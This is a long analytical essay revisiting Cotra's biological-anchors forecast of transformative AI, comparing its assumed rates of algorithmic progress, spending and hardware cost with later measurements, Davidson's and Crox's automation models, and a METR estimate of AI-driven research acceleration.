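Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained newer networks until they matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in neural networks, and counted the FLOP this took. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet test. EfficientNet, from 2019, did equally well with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many FLOP per pass, so its training took 44 times fewer FLOP. The FLOP needed had halved about every 16 months,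 an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

The figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. It reached nearly all of its final accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 training passes, and if they had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold.

Cotra also had two older sources. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano told her that Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

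From these she chose a rate and a ceiling for each anchor:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Gain per year | Most that better methods can ever save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22× | 100× |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.26× | 100× |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26× | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41× | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.41× | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41× | 100,000× |

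All these rates are slower than the one Hernandez and Brown measured. Cotra gave three reasons for lowering it. Hernandez and Brown studied narrow tasks with simple scores that many researchers could work directly to improve. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and any reduction would have to carry over from work on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

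In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra writes that of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She expected many readers to raise or lower her numbers.

### Two errors in the same direction

Later estimates for language models are close to 3× a year, compared with Cotra's 1.2× to 1.4×. The figure from her source was 1.7×, which she then lowered. If her typical rate is taken as 1.3×, that adjustment accounts for a factor of 15 over ten years, while the difference between 1.7× and 3× accounts for a factor of nearly 300. Her rate would still have been far too slow if she had used the published figure unchanged.

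Some of the evidence for a faster rate was in the same paper. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 network matched a 2014 network on a translation test with 61 times less computation, an efficiency gain of almost 4× a year. Progress on the games Go and Dota was faster still, though it was measured over short periods and within single research groups.

They also thought that 44-fold was probably an underestimate, because their method measures gains only after a network first reaches a given level, which leaves out the ideas that made that level reachable. They guessed that enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could have taken 1,000 times more computation than AlphaGo used. This omission matters a great deal for a forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet.

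Cotra's reasons for caution were sensible in 2020, and the first also applies to the translation result. But the second is much weaker now. She imagined that researchers would improve image classifiers and language models, and that some of the efficiency gains would carry over to a transformative model. Instead, language models became the leading candidates to be that model, and the largest companies in the field spent billions of dollars improving them directly.

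Several early readers questioned how fast Cotra projected the requirement would fall. Kokotajlo worried that it might fall faster. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose main complaint was about hardware, remarked that the whole forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the fullest correction in 2022. He argued that methods were improving faster for language models than for vision models. He also thought that Cotra had left out improvements in the software that gets more work from each chip, such as compilers and programming libraries, on which an industry was spending billions. His best guess was that the computation needed for training halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years. This change, together with a lower estimate of the computation a brain-like model needs and different weights on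 the anchors, moved the median date at which the training computation becomes affordable from 2052 to 2036.

Hobbhahn's rate is equivalent to 1.5× to 1.7× a year, so it did little more than reverse Cotra's downward adjustment. His other criticism may have been more valuable. Cotra's model used a wide probability distribution for the compute needed for training but a fixed number for the rate of algorithmic progress, which made the final forecast look more certain than it was. Astral Codex Ten adds that using a range of rates would have allowed a formal test of which inputs mattered most, and that the test would probably have identified algorithmic progress as one of them.

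### Assumed and measured growth

According to Alexander's retrospective, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but measured growth was 10.7×. The measured figure combines 3.6× growth in physical computation (the match with Cotra's figure is a coincidence) with 3× from better methods. Alexander took the data from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's measurements.

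In his own summary, Crox puts the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5× a year and the measured growth at about 12×. The two measured figures are close, and differ only in whether physical computation grew by 3.6× or 4×. For expected growth, Crox's figure seems to describe the long run better than Alexander's 3.6×, because Cotra's assumptions about prices, budgets and methods multiply out to between 2.3× and 2.6×. Alexander's figure would be reasonable for the first few years, because Cotra's budgets grow faster before 2025 than after.

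The choice matters less for the true rate than for the size of her mistake. GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3×10^34, which leaves a gap of exactly 11 orders of magnitude. The time needed to close it is:

Years = 11 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

| | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, Crox | 2.5× | 27.6 |
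| Expected, Alexander | 3.6× | 19.8 |
| Measured, Alexander | 10.7× | 10.7 |
| Measured, Crox | 12× | 10.2 |

A project would reach the medium-horizon requirement between 2040 and 2048 at the expected rates, but around 2031 if growth continued at the measured rates. This is roughly why Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives a date near 2030.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. He is right on his own figures, under which the gap would close in 12 years. On Crox's figures it would take about 14 years, because physical computation also grew about twice as fast each year as the model assumed, so better methods account for only a little more than half of the shortfall in orders of magnitude. Shah says in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that another main cause is that Cotra left out AI's help with its own development.

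Cotra's ceilings on savings from better methods also have to change. At 3× a year from 2020, methods would have become 100 times more efficient during 2024, using up the savings she allowed for the short-horizon anchor. They would have become 1,000 times more efficient by 2026, so the savings for the medium-horizon anchor would be running out now. To close the gap in 10.7 years, better methods must provide a saving of more than 100,000-fold. If the saving stopped at 1,000-fold, growth in physical computation would have to make up the difference, and the gap would take over 14 years to close.

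### How solid is the threefold rate?

The usual source for it is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, most of them from published papers, on standard sets of text. They then took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for Chinchilla and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed. In simplified form:

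Error = E + A / (P × p^t)^α + B / (D × d^t)^β

P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, t is time in years, and p and d are the yearly gains in parameter and data efficiency. The rest are constants. Training computation is proportional to P × D, so its efficiency improves by a factor of p × d each year. If p and d were both 1.7, the computation required would fall by a factor of 2.9 a year.

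Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Even the slow end of the interval, a 1.8-fold reduction each year, is faster than any rate Cotra assumed. Over nine years, their estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction, but they point out that no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large.

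The calculation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, calls this clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than calculated.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain experimentally by replacing newer components of a small modern language model with older ones. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. The product of their separate effects was 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was under 100-fold.

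They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, with the LSTM, which many language models used before 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, its advantage grows to 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

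This makes the measured rate of progress depend on which design is used for comparison. An LSTM falls further behind today's models each year because training budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. The same models can therefore show rapid progress every year compared with an older design but none compared with a recent one.

The right starting point for Cotra's forecast is 2020, when training methods already included the transformer, so the 352-fold gain does not lower her requirement. The remaining gain by 2023 is 3.7 × 2.6, or about tenfold, and some of that also predates 2020. On this evidence alone, a rate of 3× a year since 2020 looks too high.

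But Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or training after the text-prediction stage, two areas where much of the recent effort has gone. As Epoch AI points out, they also extrapolated from tiny experiments, each under 10^18 FLOP, to budgets about 100,000 times larger.

A comparison in the same review avoids the starting-point problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparing its score with those of the older GPT models implies that training efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year. This is a single case, and companies can prepare models for a well-known exam. Still, the baseline is the one Cotra used, and even 2× a year is well above her rate.

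Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including the stages after text prediction, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland found that most methods gave 2.5× to 3.5× at a fixed level of performance, and settled on 6.3× overall. A rate of 3× a year is a defensible middle value for text prediction alone, but may be too low for training as a whole. A rate of 1.3× would be hard to defend on any of this evidence, though Whitfill's objection means it is still possible.

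Cotra forecasts improvements in methods separately from growth in computation, but if much of the gain from better methods depends on scale, the two are also less independent than she assumed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. If budgets stopped growing, methods would then improve more slowly too, and the later part of her forecast would move further into the future. The past year is some evidence that the two are not very closely linked, because Epoch AI reports that models improved without much growth in training computation. Better data is the more likely explanation for that improvement.

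### Catching up and getting there first

Estimated rates of progress are much higher when they compare the first model to reach a capability level with the later model that matched it using the least training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* makes this comparison using scores on an index of many benchmarks. By its estimate, the compute needed to match an existing model halves about every two months.

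Part of the reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. Distillation saves computation for a company that is catching up, but someone has to train the teacher first. The first transformative model will have no transformative teacher, so a rate of 60× a year is little help in predicting when that model will arrive. The rate is more relevant to how quickly others could copy the model.

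### Cheaper training is not cheaper use

The cost of running a finished model has also fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall at 47 per cent a quarter since 2023.

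Putting 13× into Cotra's second step would be a mistake, because the price of an answer also falls when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profit margins, or when a model reaches its answer in fewer words. Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size could match it if trained on enough extra text. Training the smaller model would take several times as much computation as training Chinchilla, but each answer would take a tenth as much.

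*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach's group, tries to separate these causes. It looks only at open models, because competition keeps their prices close to cost, and divides out the falling price of hardware, which leaves a price decline of about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares this with Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures are close, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the 3× figure concerns the cost of using models and Ho and colleagues' figure concerns the cost of training them.

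The computation needed to run a model can fall along with the computation needed to train it. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to classify a photograph halved every 13 to 15 months, about as fast as the computation needed for training. With reasoning models, the two can move in opposite directions. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, learning to reason at length is worth as much as a tenfold increase in computation for text prediction, but the model then needs much more computation to run.

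Making models cheaper to run affects Cotra's date mainly after training. A transformative model has to do a large share of the world's work, and a low price per task makes that possible sooner. Cheaper use can also bring in the money for the next training run.

### Programming by hand and learning to learn

A steady yearly rate might miss two larger savings that Karnofsky mentioned, hand-written abilities and systems trained to learn.

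Hand-written programs are used alongside neural networks more than inside them. Language models still learn language, mathematics and programming through training, but people wrote the proof checker that caught faulty steps in the Riemann proof, and the search engines and other tools that AI agents use. These tools reduce the training needed, since a network that can call a calculator or a proof checker does not have to become equally reliable itself. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this reduction.

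AI models have learned to learn only in a limited way. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but this ability came from ordinary text prediction, without a separate programme of long training attempts. It has not made training far cheaper, and developers still adjust the models' parameters over trillions of tokens.

Yudkowsky expected larger surprises from new methods that are more than faster versions of old ones. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that Cotra's argument doesn't depend on modern deep learning or rule out such a change. Astral Codex Ten finds no change of that size up to 2026, and treats the 2024 arrival of reasoning models as a bend in the trend.

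If another major redesign matched the 350-fold saving from the move from LSTMs to transformers, it would bring the forecast forward by six or seven years at Cotra's growth rates, but by only about two and a half at the rates measured since. Such a design might also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than existing methods, in the small experiments where researchers first try it.

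## Market-driven spending and AI that speeds up its own development

Better training methods accounted for a little over half of the growth that Cotra missed. The rest came from physical computation, which depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how much a developer will spend on one training run. Cotra forecast each of these with a single curve, and neither curve changes with how useful AI has become.

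### The largest training run

Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, a thousand times what AlphaStar had cost in 2019. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, expected far less. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, their median guess for the most expensive run was in the tens of millions of dollars for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

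Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train. By that measure, Cotra's figure was two or three times too high, but much closer than the superforecasters' figure. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so a single training run is a small part of what a developer spends.

After 2025, Cotra's spending curve, which doubles every two years, rises too slowly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that the cost of the hardware used for the largest training run has roughly tripled each year, and its median projection for 2030 is a $200 billion cluster. Cotra's curve gives $5.7 billion for a run in 2030 and reaches $200 billion only in 2040. Epoch's figure is for a whole cluster, which a company uses for many runs, whereas Cotra's is for a single run. If a run takes four months of a cluster's four-year life,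 its share of the $200 billion is about $17 billion, still three times Cotra's figure for 2030.

### The price of computation

In 2022 Cotra concluded that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She made three corrections:

- She had used the price of a chip from 2018. Its successor did two to three times as much per dollar.
- She had used the public rental price, but large companies paid two to three times less.
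- She had assumed that developers got a third of a chip's theoretical speed. They were now getting about half.

Together these multiply her starting figure by 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), from 10^17 to nearly 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At her growth rates, that brings the forecast forward by less than three years.

She kept her growth rate of about 32 per cent a year. Epoch AI has measured rates of 35 to 60 per cent, so this was one of her more accurate estimates.

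The correction may have been too large. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that works out to roughly 6×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's original curve gives 3×10^17 for that year, and the corrected one gives nearly 3×10^18. Companies that own their chips pay less than the rental price, so the true figure is probably between the two curves.

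Her errors on price and budget partly cancelled out. Together, her original assumptions put the largest training run of 2025 at 4×10^26 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Is it just Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name for the steady fall in the price of computing. Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast depends almost entirely on this fall in price. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even a very large amount of it eventually becomes affordable, and the biological anchors only affect how soon that happens.

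Scott Alexander replied that there is nothing wrong with a forecast that depends on one very important number. But he agreed that it can mislead, because a calculation with so many inputs seems to depend on all of them when it may depend mainly on whether Moore's law will hold.

To test the objection, one can assume that computing stopped getting cheaper in 2025 and keep Cotra's other assumptions. The short-horizon anchor would then cost $250 billion once methods had improved as far as they could. A project could afford that in about 2041, roughly five years later than in the original forecast. The medium-horizon anchor would cost $75 trillion, far more than 1 per cent of any country's output this century. Nostalgebraist is therefore right about the more demanding anchors. He is also right about the later decades, because in Cotra's forecast budgets and methods reach their limits between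 about 2040 and 2053, and almost all growth after that comes from cheaper computing.

His objection has mattered much less in practice. Effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year, and falling prices account for only an eighth to a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Larger budgets and better methods account for the rest, so a forecast for the next few years depends mainly on whether budgets keep growing and methods keep improving.

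### The loop that the trend lines leave out

Karnofsky had already warned that AI might speed up its own development by earning money for larger training runs and doing some of the research behind the next model. Cotra's curves include neither effect. They don't adjust the growth of budgets for how well AI products sell, or the rate at which methods improve for who is doing the research.

In 2022 Cotra cited AI speeding up its own development as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but first get AI that makes AI research ten times faster, they would need only one year.

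By then her colleague Tom Davidson was already modelling how AI could speed up its own development. He published the result in January 2023, but an engineer who worked on it recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson keeps Cotra's idea that a certain amount of effective compute is enough for an AI that can do everything. He then asks what less capable AI would do on the way there:

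1. He assumes that an AI able to do every task people are paid for would take 10^36 FLOP to train with the methods of 2022, in line with Cotra's anchors.
2. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI "can automate" a task if organisations would profit from handing it over and could do so within a year of making it a priority.
3. He estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. His central estimate is four orders of magnitude, within a range of one to nine.
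4. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks and people move to the ones that remain.
5. AI also takes over tasks in software research and chip design, so methods improve and prices fall faster.
6. When AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending grows much faster.
7. Better methods, cheaper chips and bigger budgets all increase the effective compute of the next training run, and the cycle repeats from step 4.

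There is little evidence for the size of the gap in step 3. Human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, yet people differ greatly in the jobs they can do, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and the improvement seems smaller than the step from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them, which suggests a larger gap.

In step 5, tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. Davidson uses a standard formula from economics, which for two equally important groups of tasks is:

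Output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A is the work done on tasks AI has taken over, and B is the work done on tasks that still need people. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. If A and B both start at 1 and B stays there, output cannot exceed 4, however large A becomes. The loop becomes explosive only when few tasks still need people.

Davidson also roughly calculates how quickly AI software would improve once AI can do all the research. If 20,000 researchers now double the software's efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of human work. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by then, so it will take 4 million years of work. A developer that has just spent four months and 10^32 FLOP on training can use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies of the new AI. Dividing 4 million years of work among 100 million copies gives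 about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson says roughly a month.

With his best-guess inputs, AI can do every task by about 2040. When he varied the inputs over many runs, the median was 2043, compared with about 2053 without the loop. AI takes around three years to go from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them.

### Objections to Davidson's model

The model calculates the requirement for every level of automation from just two numbers, the requirement for all tasks and the gap. This has an odd consequence if someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the requirement for 20 per cent of tasks. The middle column below shows his central values, and the last column shows the result of the change.

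| Share of tasks AI can automate | Effective FLOP, central values | With harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4×10^30 | 3×10^29 |
| 10% | 10^31 | 3×10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5×10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

The hardest tasks have become harder, but the easiest have become about ten times easier, and investors recognise AI's potential two and a half years sooner. This result is unrealistic. It comes from a fault in the code, not in the idea of the feedback loop, and a different formula for the curve removes it.

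Davidson also concluded that, for a given final requirement, a slower climb from 20 to 100 per cent means reaching 100 per cent earlier, because useful AI appears sooner and begins to help. That holds only if whatever slows the climb has no other effects. A shortage of good training data, for example, could slow the climb, disappoint investors and delay the final stage.

Alexander worried that a model with more than sixty adjustable inputs will tend to produce whatever date its author finds reasonable. He noted that in 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Davidson's median was three years later than hers, even though he had added a powerful reason to expect AI sooner.

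Davidson's investors wake up around 2034. Spending on AI took off about ten years earlier.

### Crox's rerun

In 2025, Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with the much faster ones that Epoch AI had measured. He also re-estimated how much of the work of AI research existing systems could already do. His central estimate was 2.5 per cent for models from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1.

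The second change lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. Crox put those models at about 10^27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 per cent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so an AI model that has already reached 2.5 per cent has a little over five to go.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 2040 |
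| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of present abilities only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios | 2030 |

Crox's headline date is 2030. The three scenarios, which use different assumptions about present abilities and future growth, give dates of 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035.

These results qualify Alexander's argument that Cotra's forecast was too late because it got one rate wrong, that of algorithmic progress. Crox's faster growth covers physical computation as well as algorithms, yet together they move Davidson's date only to 2034. The new estimate of what AI could already do has at least as large an effect, and Cotra's forecast makes almost no use of such evidence.

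The 2.5 per cent figure is a guess, as Crox says, and he also tried 1 and 10 per cent. He based it on AI research, which is probably easier to automate than most work, and then applied it to the whole economy. But the original curve must be wrong, because it implies that a model with less than about 10^30 effective FLOP could automate nothing, and programmers were already paying for help from models with a thousandth of that.

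His most aggressive scenario has full automation by the end of 2026, which will not happen. His central scenario, in which AI barely speeds up progress before 2028, may be too cautious in that respect.

### How much further spending can grow

Spending cannot triple every year for long. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run, which her budgets reach in the early 2040s, would be about $300 billion for the United States today. A $200 billion cluster in 2030 would cost two thirds of that, and another year of tripling would raise the cost to $600 billion.

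Epoch AI expects growth in investment to slow to about 20 per cent a year after 2030, when power stations and chip factories can no longer keep up. Its researchers first assumed higher spending but cut it because it would have required an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. The largest computing cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in their conservative scenario, where AI progress disappoints, and $1 trillion in their aggressive one, where investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue.

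Much of the difference depends on whether lenders or investors will provide the money before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI expected spending to keep tripling partly because revenue was growing about as fast. A company that has borrowed to build a cluster still has to repay the loan if customers don't appear, so a bad year could stop the loop well before power or chips ran out.

There was little sign of a slowdown in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That figure includes computers used to serve customers and reflects orders companies placed some time ago.

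Crox expected energy to be the first physical limit, at about 10^29 FLOP for a single run. If methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2031, the medium-horizon anchor's requirement will fall from 3×10^34 FLOP to about 2×10^29, close to that limit. If growth in budgets slowed before then, each further tenfold increase in effective compute would take about 17 months instead of 10 or 11. This would delay the medium-horizon date by a year or two, and the dates for the more demanding anchors by longer.

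### A measured speed-up at one laboratory

By November 2026, outside researchers from METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, trying to measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

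The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up.

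Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that is even roughly right, most of the gain in individual researchers' productivity does not carry over to the finished model.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI as new inputs to their model. Even the most aggressive version of the model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

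They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways:

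| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

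The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from recent data about one company.

### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much.

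Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics question how independent METR can be, because it depends on Anthropic for access, although it took no payment. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

The number also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. The acceleration is also hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

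The index covers well-specified tasks, which AI does best. Naam found slower progress on everyday research work, but that may not apply to Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the results differ because of the companies themselves or because of how progress was measured.

Converting the speed-up into Cotra's terms shows how much this uncertainty matters. At 12-fold growth a year from GPT-3 in mid-2020, effective compute reaches about 3×10^30 FLOP at the end of 2026, four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and each pace simply continues, the gap closes as follows:

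| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Gap closes |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no speed-up) | autumn 2030 |
| 1.1 | spring 2030 |
| 1.4 | summer 2029 |
| 1.9 | end of 2028 |
| 2.9 | spring 2028 |

Across the whole disputed range, the date changes by about two and a half years. Someone who rejects METR's estimate entirely still gets a date about 20 years before Cotra's median if spending keeps growing and the medium-horizon anchor is about right.

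The estimate matters more for what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computers. He divides the loop into three links:

- Better models supply more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
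- More labour produces more research. He has changed his mind only slightly here, since a shortage of computing for experiments could still hold research back.
- More research produces better models. This link looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

He points out that doubting the first link gives a sceptic more reason to accept the third, because if AI did not cause the faster progress, then progress must have become easier for some other reason.

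*Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the step after that. He argues that METR's evidence should not change the minds of people who expect a long wait, because METR studied AI that does AI research. These people usually doubt that such AI would quickly master everything else, since it would need data from other fields that may be slow to collect. METR's evidence also doesn't settle how soon the jump in economic growth that Cotra tried to forecast will come.

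## Whether labour, data or training set-ups hold progress back more than computing power

Cotra's date is the year in which somebody can afford the training computation, so it forecasts transformative AI only if paying for that computation is the main obstacle. Karnofsky says the forecast assumes that transformative AI would probably follow if a developer could pay for all the computing power needed to train a model on the key tasks, such as automating scientific work. He first wrote that the computing power would be enough, but softened this after a reader pointed out that computing power can be the scarcest input without being the only one. Epoch AI is more cautious still, and calls computing "a key bottleneck".

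Other inputs may be scarcer than computing power, including researchers, experiments, data and, above all, training set-ups that let an AI attempt the key task a huge number of times. A chess program can play itself millions of times because the rules determine who wins. Nobody has a comparable set-up for training an AI to choose research directions or run a hospital.

Cotra conceded part of this objection in 2020. She wrote that a precise forecast would lower the probability for each year to allow for the chance that "datasets and environments are not available" when the computing power is. She expected this to matter most in the first few years of the forecast. Karnofsky later called this one of the most compelling objections to the forecast, and thought a longer discussion of it would have made the draft much stronger.

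### Money and time

Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each to build training tasks for five years. Karnofsky added that if computing became plentiful and good training tasks became the main obstacle, the whole field would start working on them. He expected somebody to succeed, given several decades.

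Money is now going into both labour and training data. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT, according to figures that Tadepalli (2026) collects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. An industry now sells training data made by experts. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, puts the yearly gross revenue of Mercor, a marketplace for experts, at roughly $2 billion by mid-2026, and that of its competitor Surge AI at around $1 billion. Forethought warns that these sums include the companies' margins, ordinary piecework and sales to other customers.

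The reply that there is time to build the data and environments has weakened since 2021, because it assumed that the computing power was about 30 years away. At the growth rates measured since, the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable around 2030. That leaves ten years in total, of which only a few remain. The early period in which Cotra expected data and environments to lag may cover most of that time. A sceptic can now accept her anchors and the faster growth rates but still not expect transformative AI until the late 2030s, because training tasks take longer to build than data centres.

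Astral Codex Ten defends the assumption that computing power is the main constraint by arguing that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". Most of the money did go to compute, but spending on staff and data rose over the same years, so the improvement does not show which input was scarcest. Reasoning models, the main advance of 2024, also needed large collections of problems with checkable answers.

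### Counting a data shortage as extra computation

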